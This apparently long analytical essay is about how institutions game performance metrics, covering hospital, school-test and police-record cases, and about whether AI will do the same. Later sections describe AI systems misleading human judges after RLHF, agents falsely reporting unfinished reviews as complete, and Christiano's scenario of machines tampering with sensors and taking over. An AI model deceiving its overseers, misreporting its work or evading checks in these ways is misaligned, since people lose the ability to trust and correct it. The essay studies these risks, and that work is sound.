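Four approvals are much weaker evidence if each organisation relies on the one before. Suppose any one of them, checking for itself, would miss a bad hospital 30 per cent of the time. Four independent checks would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If three of the four accept the first one's opinion, the chance that all four miss it is still 30 per cent. Bevan and Hood had warned in 2006 that the audit hole was getting wider, because assessors were moving from site visits to self-assessment and existing data.

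These regulators look more like deceived overseers than the managers in Phoenix do. In *Mid Staffs*, its response to the inquiry, Monitor admitted that it should not have authorised the trust and could have intervened sooner. It said it would no longer authorise any trust unless the Care Quality Commission, which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, had no major concerns about care. This is an improvement only if the new commission checks the care for itself.

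The trust had a clearer warning in April 2007, when Dr Foster, a company that analyses hospital data, published figures showing 27 per cent more deaths at the trust than expected. The trust suspected its record-keeping, which was reasonable. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 deaths at a hospital and 1,270 patients die. If clerks had failed to record many patients' other illnesses, the correct prediction might be 1,200, and the excess would be only about 6 per cent. But this explanation also suited the trust best, and checking the records could not show whether nurses were answering patients' calls for help.

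The same uncertainty affects the best-known number from the scandal. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) refers to "up to 1200 deaths" between 2005 and 2009. Figures like this come from subtracting expected deaths from actual ones. Francis had warned in an earlier report that this calculation cannot show how many people died because of poor care.

Monitor's approval probably added little to the harm, since the investigation began so soon afterwards. The trust's earlier decision to cut spending mattered more. In 2006–07 the trust set out to save about £10 million, partly by cutting more than 150 posts, although some wards already had too few nurses. The board had no reliable information about care on those wards, so it could not tell how the savings would affect patients.

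## How false figures are found out

Relatives of patients at Stafford Hospital knew more about the care on its wards than the regulators who approved it. False figures often come to light when someone finally listens to people like these relatives, who do not depend on the people being judged. Overseers need not wait for that to happen. They can commission a second measurement, check the reported data for signs of tampering, or go back to the records behind the data. They can also encourage insiders to talk, or stop letting people report on themselves.

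### Measuring growth from space

Researchers have used national tests, patient surveys and homicide counts to check reported figures, but a dictatorship can control all of those. The economist Luis Martínez (2022) checked governments' growth figures against the light that American satellites record at night.

As an economy grows, people light more streets, shops and factories. Martínez compared changes in light with changes in reported gross domestic product (GDP) in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. In simplified form, he estimated

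$$\ln(\text{GDP}_{it})=a_i+b_t+(\beta+\gamma A_{it})\,\ln(\text{light}_{it})+\dots$$

The terms a and b remove lasting differences between countries and changes that affect every country in the same year. The variable A measures how unfree country i is in year t, as rated by the campaigning organisation Freedom House. β is how fast reported GDP rises with light in a free country, and γ is the extra rise in an unfree one. If all governments reported equally honestly, and light followed true growth in the same way everywhere, γ would be zero.

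Suppose a 10 per cent increase in night-time light accompanies a 2 per cent increase in reported GDP in a democracy, but a 2.7 per cent increase in an autocracy. The autocracy then seems to be overstating its growth by 35 per cent. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, so a government that reports 5 per cent growth may have achieved only 3.7 per cent.

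Martínez found that the gap remained after he allowed for many economic differences that might let dictatorships produce the same output with less light. He also found little sign of the gap in countries still poor enough to qualify for cheap World Bank loans, where the motive to exaggerate would disappear because a higher reported income could cost the government money. Exaggeration explains this pattern better than a difference in the use of light, which would not obviously disappear in those countries.

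John Gibson and colleagues (2021) are less confident in the satellite data because the older images blur light across neighbouring areas, cannot distinguish between very bright places, and are not calibrated consistently from year to year. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, who also used night lights, concluded that China's growth may have been higher than its government reported. This can be consistent with Martínez's result, which is an average over many countries and therefore weak evidence about any one of them. Night lights would also become less useful if lenders began to reward countries for them, because governments could leave street lamps on to increase the measured light.

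### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

A second measurement can be expensive, and for past years it may be impossible, but tampering sometimes leaves traces in the reported data. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for them in Chicago pupils' answers to every question of a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. School staff had a good opportunity to change these answers, because they "cleaned" the sheets before sending them off, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

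Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, combined two signals. One was a class whose scores jumped and then fell back, since pupils do not keep knowledge that they never had. They ranked each class's average gain against other classes, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

$$\text{fluctuation}=(\text{rank of this year's gain})^2+(1-\text{rank of next year's gain})^2$$

A class that ranks 0.95 this year, and whose pupils rank 0.10 the next, scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. If an excellent teacher produced the same jump, her pupils should keep more of what they learned. If they rank 0.60 the next year, the class scores 1.06.

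The other signal was odd patterns in the answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how alike the pupils' answers were overall and checked whether the answers were unusually alike on only a few questions. Finally, they looked for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

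Either signal can appear without cheating. Scores may fluctuate because a class had a bad teacher before or after a good one, and pupils may give similar answers because they had the same lessons. In most classes the two signals were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large score fluctuations rose steeply. Suppose that 7 of the 100 classes with the most suspicious answers would have large fluctuations if they followed the pattern in ordinary classes, but 30 do. The estimated number of classes that cheated is then the difference, 23.

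Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The estimate ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent depending on the cut-off for "suspicious". After 1996, when Chicago began penalising schools and holding back pupils based on these scores, cheating rose in low-achieving classes but not in the others.

The district then gave them a chance to test the method. Its head, Arne Duncan, had read their work and invited them to choose classrooms for retesting in spring 2002. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe the result. Three to four weeks after the official test, trained staff from the district gave 117 classrooms another version of it and guarded the answer sheets. These were the gains in reading since the previous year, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points:

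| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Low effort is unlikely to explain the suspected classes' losses, even though staff told pupils that the retest would not affect them. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers scored slightly higher on the retest, although in mathematics they lost 3.3 points, against more than 10 in both suspected groups. The method could therefore clear good teachers as well as expose cheats. The best predictor of a fall was a pattern of right answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones. Blocks of identical answers look the most incriminating, but they were a much weaker predictor.

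The method often misses moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt changed three answers to correct ones for a quarter of a class, the method detected the changes only 4 per cent of the time. With six answers changed for half the class, it detected them less than 60 per cent of the time. Scores vary so much from year to year that a weak class with a little illicit help does not stand out.

A cheat who knows the method can also stay below its threshold. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, the family doctor who murdered his patients. The inquiry into his crimes recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in general practices, which would have identified him in 1988 if someone had applied it to his records. But Bevan and Hood think he would have kept his numbers below any published threshold, while the system would have cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

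### Going back to the first call

Some records are harder to manipulate because people make them before anyone knows how they will affect a target. When somebody rings the police, a call handler logs what the caller says. An inspector can later check this log for burglaries or assaults that are missing from the list of recorded crimes.

Inspectors checked police crime records in England and Wales in 2014, after other checks had raised doubts about them. The Office for National Statistics had found that between 2006–07 and 2011–12, police figures for a comparable set of crimes fell by 33 per cent, while a household survey showed only a 17 per cent fall. In late 2013 a London police constable, James Patrick, told a parliamentary committee that officers were manipulating crime records. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label, a mark of quality, from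 police-recorded crime.

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary then examined more than 10,000 reports of crime across all 43 police forces. It estimated that police had failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violent offences and 26 per cent for sexual offences. The inspectors checked 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that involved reports of rape.

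A sample of this size gives a good national estimate but a poor ranking of police forces. Divided equally, it would include about 240 reports per force. If the true share of missing crimes in one force were 19 per cent, its sample could easily show anything from 14 to 24 per cent.

The inspectors also could not tell from the files why an officer had recorded nothing. They blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules as well as pressure from targets. They could not find crimes that victims never reported or calls that nobody logged, so an overseer needs the household survey for those.

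Repeated inspections seem to have improved the records. The inspectorate estimated that the share of reported crimes that police recorded had risen from about 80 per cent to about 92 per cent by 2024. But better recording also made the trend misleading in the opposite direction. Recorded violence more than doubled in the five years after the inspection, partly because the count included more kinds of offence, while the household survey showed no comparable rise.

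### Getting people to talk in Atlanta

Insiders can explain what records cannot show, such as who altered a figure and on whose orders, but they also have the most to lose. Harrison describes how Soviet leaders praised whistle-blowers in principle but seldom protected them, so the colleagues and bosses they accused normally retaliated. In Atlanta, investigators had strong statistical evidence of cheating before any teacher confessed, and they might never have obtained a confession without it.

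In December 2008, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution newspaper reported statistically improbable gains at one Atlanta school. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement, a state agency, was examining the answer sheets from a test that pupils had retaken that summer. A scanner can detect the smudge left when someone erases an answer and marks another. The agency's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) gives a state average of 0.75 wrong-to-right changes per answer sheet, and averages ranging from 1.77 to 15.19 at five suspect schools.

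One of the suspect schools was in Atlanta. Its district replied that there was no evidence without a confession and that nobody had a motive. The state's auditors told the board of education that the school stood to gain prestige and money, and that the district's reply showed no "meaningful desire to arrive at the truth" (GOSA, 2009).

GOSA then had the testing company count erasures on the spring 2009 test for every elementary and middle school in Georgia. It flagged any class whose wrong-to-right changes were more than three standard deviations above the state average. If the counts followed a normal distribution, about one class in 740 would be that high by chance. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, report that more than a fifth of classes were flagged at 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools (3 per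 cent) elsewhere in the state.

Numbers like these rule out chance, but they do not show who was responsible. Pupils erase more answers when a teacher tells them to check their work, though hardly enough to explain the worst classes. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, an earlier commission using a different standard had concluded that widespread cheating was limited to 12 schools, while state officials considered 43 schools most suspicious.

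In August 2010 the governor, Sonny Perdue, appointed three special investigators from outside the school system: a former state attorney general, a lawyer and a former police officer. Early on, they checked the erasure counts at the testing company by examining answer sheets by hand. They found more erasures than the scanners had, because the scanners did not count doubtful ones. Atlanta magazine's *The Big Break* describes how the former police officer, Richard Hyde, spent weeks at a school where the state had flagged three-quarters of the classrooms, eating in the cafeteria and talking to secretaries and nurses whom nobody had questioned before.

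A third-grade teacher there eventually confessed. She said she belonged to a small group that the principal trusted, and that the group changed answers in a windowless room, sometimes wearing gloves. She agreed to record conversations with her colleagues. The investigators promised not to prosecute other teachers who told the truth, and to try to help them keep their licences.

The final report names 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed, and finds cheating at 44 of the 56 schools examined. The case against those who did not confess varies in strength. The investigators claimed only that each of the 38 principals on the list was involved or should have known. A promise not to prosecute can also tempt people to accuse others falsely. But the physical evidence did not depend on testimony, and suspicious erasures fell in 2010, after the state had revealed that it was counting them.

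Atlanta's officials could have learned of the cheating much sooner. According to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), the district ignored clear warnings from as early as December 2005. The first person to report cheating to the special investigators had told his superiors months before, and they had cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him. The district had an office for internal complaints, but Wilson and colleagues found that it lacked independence and that staff had little confidence in it.

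### Taking the marking away from the school

An overseer can have outsiders produce the figures instead of trying to catch people who falsify them. Until the early 2010s, teachers in New York marked their own school's papers in the Regents examinations, which pupils need to graduate from high school. In some subjects, state rules also required them to re-mark papers that fell just short of the pass mark of 65. A teacher rereading the written answers of a pupil with 63 could often find the two extra points needed to pass.

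Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff (2019) studied exam results in New York City and estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the pass marks. Scores bunched at 65 and just above, much as departures from English emergency departments bunched at four hours. In 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state stopped schools from re-marking papers that fell just short, and most of the excess disappeared. The rest disappeared after the city moved all marking away from pupils' own schools.

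Dee and colleagues found no sign that pressure on schools or bonuses for teachers had caused the inflation. Teachers seem to have inflated scores mainly to help their pupils. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because nobody made these pupils learn the basics properly. Honest marking therefore made pupils at risk of dropping out less likely to graduate, a harm that a state could reduce by changing its graduation rules.

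The Chicago data also suggest that cheating depends partly on who gives the test. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating was about 50 per cent more likely in classes where teachers tested their own pupils. Only third-grade teachers were allowed to do this, so part of the difference could come from the pupils' age.

Outside marking does not prevent cheating if the school can change the answer sheets first. In Georgia, an outside company marked the tests by machine, but the answer sheets stayed in the schools for days before going to the scanner, and some teachers changed answers during that time.

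### Making checks harder to prepare for

Bevan and Hood propose that overseers keep some details of a check secret until it is over. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the cameras' locations but not which ones are working or what speed will trigger them. A ministry could similarly publish in advance its rules for choosing measures, and reveal afterwards which measures it used.

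Suppose a ministry has 20 measures for judging hospitals and picks four by lottery at the end of the year. A manager who games one measure has only a one-in-five chance of benefiting, while one who improves the whole hospital benefits whichever four are picked. The disadvantage, as with drawing fresh test questions every year, is that some good hospitals will get bad ratings by chance.

They also want an independent body to audit performance data, like the "Office of Performance Data" that the political scientist Robert Behn has advocated. Formal independence is not enough, however. Harrison notes that Stalin gave the job of telling him the truth to a few specialised agencies, including the party control commission. By the late 1950s the commission was receiving more than 10,000 petitions a year and investigating about 1,000. But it worked for the party, which needed its politically valuable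 members, so it tended to discount evidence against them.

Their third proposal is for inspectors to visit in person, sometimes at random. Staff often want to talk, and in research that Bevan and Hood cite on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, an employee gave inspectors a useful tip on almost every visit. Staff in the Bristol heart surgery unit were distressed by what was happening there, and might have told a visitor what the statistics did not show. Bevan and Hood do not expect any of these measures to eliminate gaming.

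### Who has a reason to look

The checks that worked relied on information that the people being judged did not control, such as satellite images, a guarded retest or a call log. They also needed someone with a reason to act on that information. A newspaper has a reason to expose false scores because doing so gains readers, and an inspector has a reason to find unrecorded crimes because that is his job. Soviet purchasers knew exactly how much steel had failed to arrive, but they kept quiet because they needed the supplier's goodwill.

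Chicago's school district had information about cheating for years before it used it. According to Jacob and Levitt, the district already retested about 100 classrooms a year, and had recently chosen those with the largest gains. Yet they knew of only one time in a decade when the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on the test. In 2002, the budget covered retests for no more than 120 classrooms, although their earlier research implied that about 200 cheated each year. Officials limited the number of retests at any one school because principals objected, and a few principals and parents refused to allow them. The district investigated the 29 classrooms whose scores fell most on the retest. According to The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, it later fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals.

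## The argument from institutions to AI

The checks that exposed cheating in Chicago and Atlanta relied on people outside the schools who could tell a real answer sheet from an altered one. Paul Christiano worries that AI will gradually make such checks useless. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with the tendency of institutions to favour goals that are easy to measure. One of his contrasts is "reducing reported crimes, vs. actually preventing crime". His argument has roughly these steps:

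1. Institutions already find it easier to pursue what they can measure than what they care about.
2. Machine learning makes this difference larger, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones raise the measured result.
3. As people hand more decisions to such systems, reported results move further and further away from actual ones.
4. People correct the failures they notice, until correction becomes too complex for them and they hand that to machines too, which again pursue something measurable.
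5. People therefore lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that something has gone wrong.

In his policing example, automated law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, but eventually it does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Separately, he warns that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence.

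The record of police forces, factories, schools and hospitals strongly supports the claim about institutions but is much weaker evidence for the claims about machines. Christiano himself wrote under the post that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Whether gaming needs people

The argument extends more easily to machines if gaming doesn't depend on human motives. John and colleagues claim that what they call proxy failure occurs in brains, markets and bureaucracies alike. Dopamine signals, for example, help an animal learn what is good for it, but an addictive drug can produce the signals without the benefit.

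In a published commentary, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues replied that a diverse and changing pool of agents reduces proxy failure. If they are right, the danger depends on how varied the agents are, and a million copies of one chatbot may vary less than a million officials.

The biological examples have another weakness. A police chief has a goal that his officers can fail to serve, but evolution has no overseer, so a biologist has to decide what a peacock's tail is a proxy for before calling it a failure. The examples make it plausible that selection alone can separate a number from an outcome, but they are weak evidence of how far apart the two will get in a trained AI system.

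### How much further a machine can search

A wider search increases the gap between reported and actual results, but it doesn't necessarily make the actual results worse. In the earlier promotion example, choosing from more commanders added much more error than real improvement, but the outcome still got slightly better. The outcome gets worse only if the search finds strategies that improve the number by doing harm, or that push it beyond the range where it tracks the outcome. A machine that tries a million strategies is also more likely to find those.

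One critic of Christiano doubts that machine learning differs enough from earlier tools to justify the worry. George Dantzig, who invented a practical method for optimising many kinds of plan in the late 1940s, used it to have a computer choose his diet. The computer's diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he took vinegar off the list of foods, the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to using common sense. The critic thinks people try a new method everywhere, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. The critic also asked why measurability should matter more than machine learning's other limitations, such as its need for large amounts of data.

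Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything, but people can't check a system's decisions first if it acts on its own, or catch its mistakes early if they take years to appear. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 supports both sides. Rewarding the model for users' approval helped make it flatter them, but the company noticed and began withdrawing it within three days.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's post, imagined an AI system that has to reduce crime. It first makes the crime report forms longer so that fewer people complete them, and its overseers soon notice and forbid this. Hobson thought the system would need many corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and he expected its aims to diverge only moderately from people's. But repeated correction also selects for tricks that overseers can't recognise. If they can recognise 90 of the 100 available tricks,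 a system that keeps trying will end up using one of the other ten, and the overseers will stop seeing incidents.

### A world with no reports of trouble

Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, imagines a society that corrects every failure it notices. Machines run factories, finance and defence, and people judge the machines by their results because they can no longer follow the machines' reasoning. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

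People respond sensibly by penalising fraud that comes to light later, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors, and this works for years. People are healthier and live in beautiful new homes. But machines now build the sensors and carry out the audits, and nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without relying on another machine. People also train systems to warn them of danger, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, so nobody can tell which warnings are true. In the end, machines take over the sensors, make them report that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

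In the Soviet frauds, the buyer of the missing steel knew it was missing, even if he kept quiet, but in Christiano's story nobody knows, because every check depends on machines trained to prevent reports of trouble. He does not offer the story as a forecast. In it, controlling AI is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he thinks a difference that large has perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance in each case.

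In 2019 Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, asked Christiano why systems would not tamper with their sensors much earlier. Christiano replied that most ways of doing so pass through stages that a weaker AI system could recognise, so training would penalise them. Shulman thought that a society with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo much of the earlier damage. Whether he is right depends on how long people can check the AI's work.

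Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises an economic model in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while human capacity limits how much of that work people can verify. An overseer can still monitor a large volume of decisions by checking a random sample. If 3 per cent of a machine's decisions are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one bad decision about 95 per cent of the time, whether the machine made ten thousand decisions or ten million. The sample is useless, however, if the person checking it cannot recognise a bad decision, as in Christiano's story.

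### What would make the loss permanent

After outsiders exposed the problems, Chicago fired teachers, and English police forces improved their records. Clarke (2020) asks in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* what might prevent a similar recovery if AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

Some obstacles would mainly cause delay. A company or government that gives up a useful system falls behind rivals that keep theirs. Executives who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. People also disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because all the available figures are improving.

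Clarke thinks two further obstacles could make the loss permanent. Society may come to depend on the systems as it does on electricity, and close the medical and law schools that could train human replacements. The systems may also resist correction by making the figures look so good that nobody objects or, if they can plan far ahead, by undermining their opponents. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once AI systems do most of the world's work, almost everyone who could reverse the change will be an AI system that does not want to.

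Clarke's closest precedent is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered heavily in wars with tribes that had them. The settlers used the land to gain power, and later broke agreements, confiscated territory and went to war. The case shows that people can lose control of their future through trades that each looked worthwhile. But the settlers arrived with their own interests, so the case fits Christiano's influence-seeking systems better than systems that merely pursue a bad metric.

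Clarke's use of CompStat is less convincing. He relies on a podcast to report that recorded crime in New York fell by 80 per cent while officers put the actual fall at about 40 per cent, and he suggests that the system may have made cities less safe. Both figures can be right only if officers cut the share of crimes they recorded by two-thirds. The health and insurance records that Franklin Zimring checked make that very unlikely.

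### Whether abler agents do more harm

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's fears do not fit what economists know about delegation. Economists call the person who delegates a principal and the one who does the work an agent. An agent who knows things the principal cannot see can often keep an extra return, called an agency rent.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, finds it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce. If today's agents produce 100 and the principal loses 20, more capable agents might produce 200 and the principal might lose 40, which leaves the principal with 160 instead of 80. Catastrophe would require losses to grow much faster than output, and Hanson knows of no support for this in a very large literature. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide their actions or coordinate easily,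 but not when they are smarter. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents.

Baker's model, applied earlier to the precinct commander, suggests when Hanson is right. In that example, each unit of effort spent relabelling files improved the metric by 2. Suppose an abler commander doubles this to 4. If her rate of pay stays the same, she puts twice as much effort into relabelling, the metric improves by 17 instead of 5, and the outcome gets worse by 1 instead of staying level. Her ability hurts the chief if he doesn't know about the relabelling, because he will think he has hired an excellent commander and keep paying for the number. If he does know, he can stop paying for the number and lose only the extra patrols.

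Economists' models seldom cover this situation, as Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found in 2020 when they asked specialists what the models imply about AI. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the agent could reason better than the principal. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. Small changes in assumptions can greatly alter the results. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither supports nor refutes the fear of catastrophe.

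They thought that new models could still help to estimate the rents that AI systems might keep for themselves. Tasks that are hard to monitor should raise these rents, while competition between cheaply copied systems should lower them. Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that unless this unawareness is very different in kind or scale with AI, models of it would be a useful addition to economics, and that people who think they would be useful should build some. Much of this work has yet to be done. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) still treats how AI agents might interact with people, and what institutions markets would then need, as open questions.

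Christiano replied to Hanson that his own concern does not depend on unusually large rents. He expects AI to make people richer in absolute terms, at least until there is a conflict. He worries that AI systems will accumulate wealth and influence of their own, and he thinks people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their standard of living. Suppose people's wealth starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year, while AI systems' wealth starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent a year. After 70 years people are about eight times richer, but AI systems own about half of all wealth.

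This answers Hanson's objection, but it makes the argument depend less on the institutional record. The police and hospital cases are about crimes that nobody prevented and patients who went without care, not about commanders and managers gradually taking control of the city. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the original post, in which corporations end up manipulating and stealing from their customers, so Hanson's reading of the post was reasonable.

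### The child employer and the doped cyclist

Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with more capable agents. A possible counterexample is Edward V of England, who was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took his throne and became Richard III. But advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, so we would need to know whether child rulers lose their thrones more often before blaming the gap in ability between ruler and adviser.

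In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky retells Ajeya Cotra's example of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references to check and no trusted adult to ask. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "sycophants" who want to please the child now regardless of the long-term consequences, and some are "schemers" who want the money and power. All of them may do equally well in any interview an eight-year-old can design.

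Cotra's child has nobody to turn to, whereas the principals in most economic models can rely on a court. The child might also read an honest account of a fraud and still not see what was wrong with it. The institutional cases lack this problem. A police chief who learns that officers filed a burglary as lost property, for example, understands at once what they did. Cotra's sycophants resemble a chatbot trained on approval more closely than Bevan and Hood's gamers do, since they need no plan beyond pleasing the person in front of them.

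Karnofsky's own analogy is about testing. The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean, while testers caught many of his rivals doping. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career. Similarly, suppose developers find that an AI system deceives people, change its training and then see less deception. The system may have become more honest, or better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

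The better a test catches careful cheating, the more a clean result should reassure the developers. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the new training produced a careful cheat. A clean result lowers that chance to about 18 per cent if the test catches such cheats 10 per cent of the time, and to about 2 per cent if it catches them 90 per cent of the time. Cycling's testers could not know how often they missed a careful doper, but AI developers may be able to measure how often their tests miss a careful cheat by deliberately training a system to deceive, as Karnofsky suggests, and testing it repeatedly.

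## Evidence of the same behaviour in trained AI systems

Since 2024, researchers have been able to test directly whether trained AI systems do what the precinct commander and the Soviet director did. Some of their evidence comes from purpose-built tests, which can isolate a cause but often use conditions that make the behaviour more likely. The rest comes from records of ordinary use, which better indicate how often people encounter the behaviour but seldom show why it happens.

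### Wrong answers that convinced more people

One early experiment bears closely on Christiano's concern because it measured how a standard form of training on human approval affected the people judging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. The experimenters knew which outputs were correct because readers without a time limit had settled the questions and each programming problem came with about 34 automatic checks.

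They trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on people's verdicts on this kind of question, and the other using a reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot study, people usually judged a program by running two or three simple checks, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest ones. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

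Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar questions | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
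| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest checks | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but hardly any more of the outputs were correct. In the first run, the judges were less accurate than random guessing.

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its wrong answers. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it backed them with invented statistics or well-chosen quotations. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every check the judges wrote. These judges, who were programmers, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

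The programming result closely resembles coaching for a test. Two simple checks stood in for 34, and the model got better at passing the two without getting better at programming, even though it had no career to protect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The fault therefore lay mainly in the metric rather than in reinforcement learning itself. But these models were small by today's standards, and judges given more than a few minutes might have been harder to mislead.

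The experiment also bears on Karnofsky's idea of deliberately training a system to deceive, to see how often a test would miss the deception. Other researchers had built a detector that identified faulty programs written by such a system almost perfectly. A similar detector did little better than chance on the models in this experiment, which had learned to mislead without being deliberately trained to do so. A test that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore still miss deception that ordinary training produces.

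### Unfinished work reported as complete

Many AI systems now work as agents that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then report what they did. Users often read only the report. Several recent studies have looked for gaps between what agents report and what they did, like the one in Cheliabinsk, where city leaders once accepted apartment blocks without roofs as finished.

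Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments program was ready for release. All the files fitted within the text each model could handle at once. The researchers checked each agent's activity log to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

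Even by this lenient standard, agents read every file in only 32 per cent of 1,140 runs. They skipped files and admitted it in 13 per cent, skipped files without mentioning it in 19 per cent, and falsely claimed a complete review in 36 per cent. The report was misleading in about four out of five incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

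These false claims could do real harm, because the files contained defects that the researchers had planted. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, 77 per cent, but their users knew not to rely on the review.

More capable models from the same developer were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to hand parts of the job to helper agents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report hid the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

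Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for appearing to have finished a job. A model that claims to have finished an easy task has generally done it, but a long or tedious task takes much more work to do and is still easy to claim as done. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for an earlier model, o3, which made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports of 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews, so either the remedy did not work for long file reviews or OpenAI did not apply it widely enough.

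The researchers made these jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user receives a false report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions, compared them with the agents' logs, and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported.

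They studied a separate set of 339 such claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. About 69 per cent overstated how well the work had gone. In one case, an agent combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". The evidence of work in its report was true, but the agent had sent the result to the wrong place, so the user's copy had not changed. On average, resolving one of these problems took about four more messages from the user and 13 minutes of recorded activity, although half took less than six minutes.

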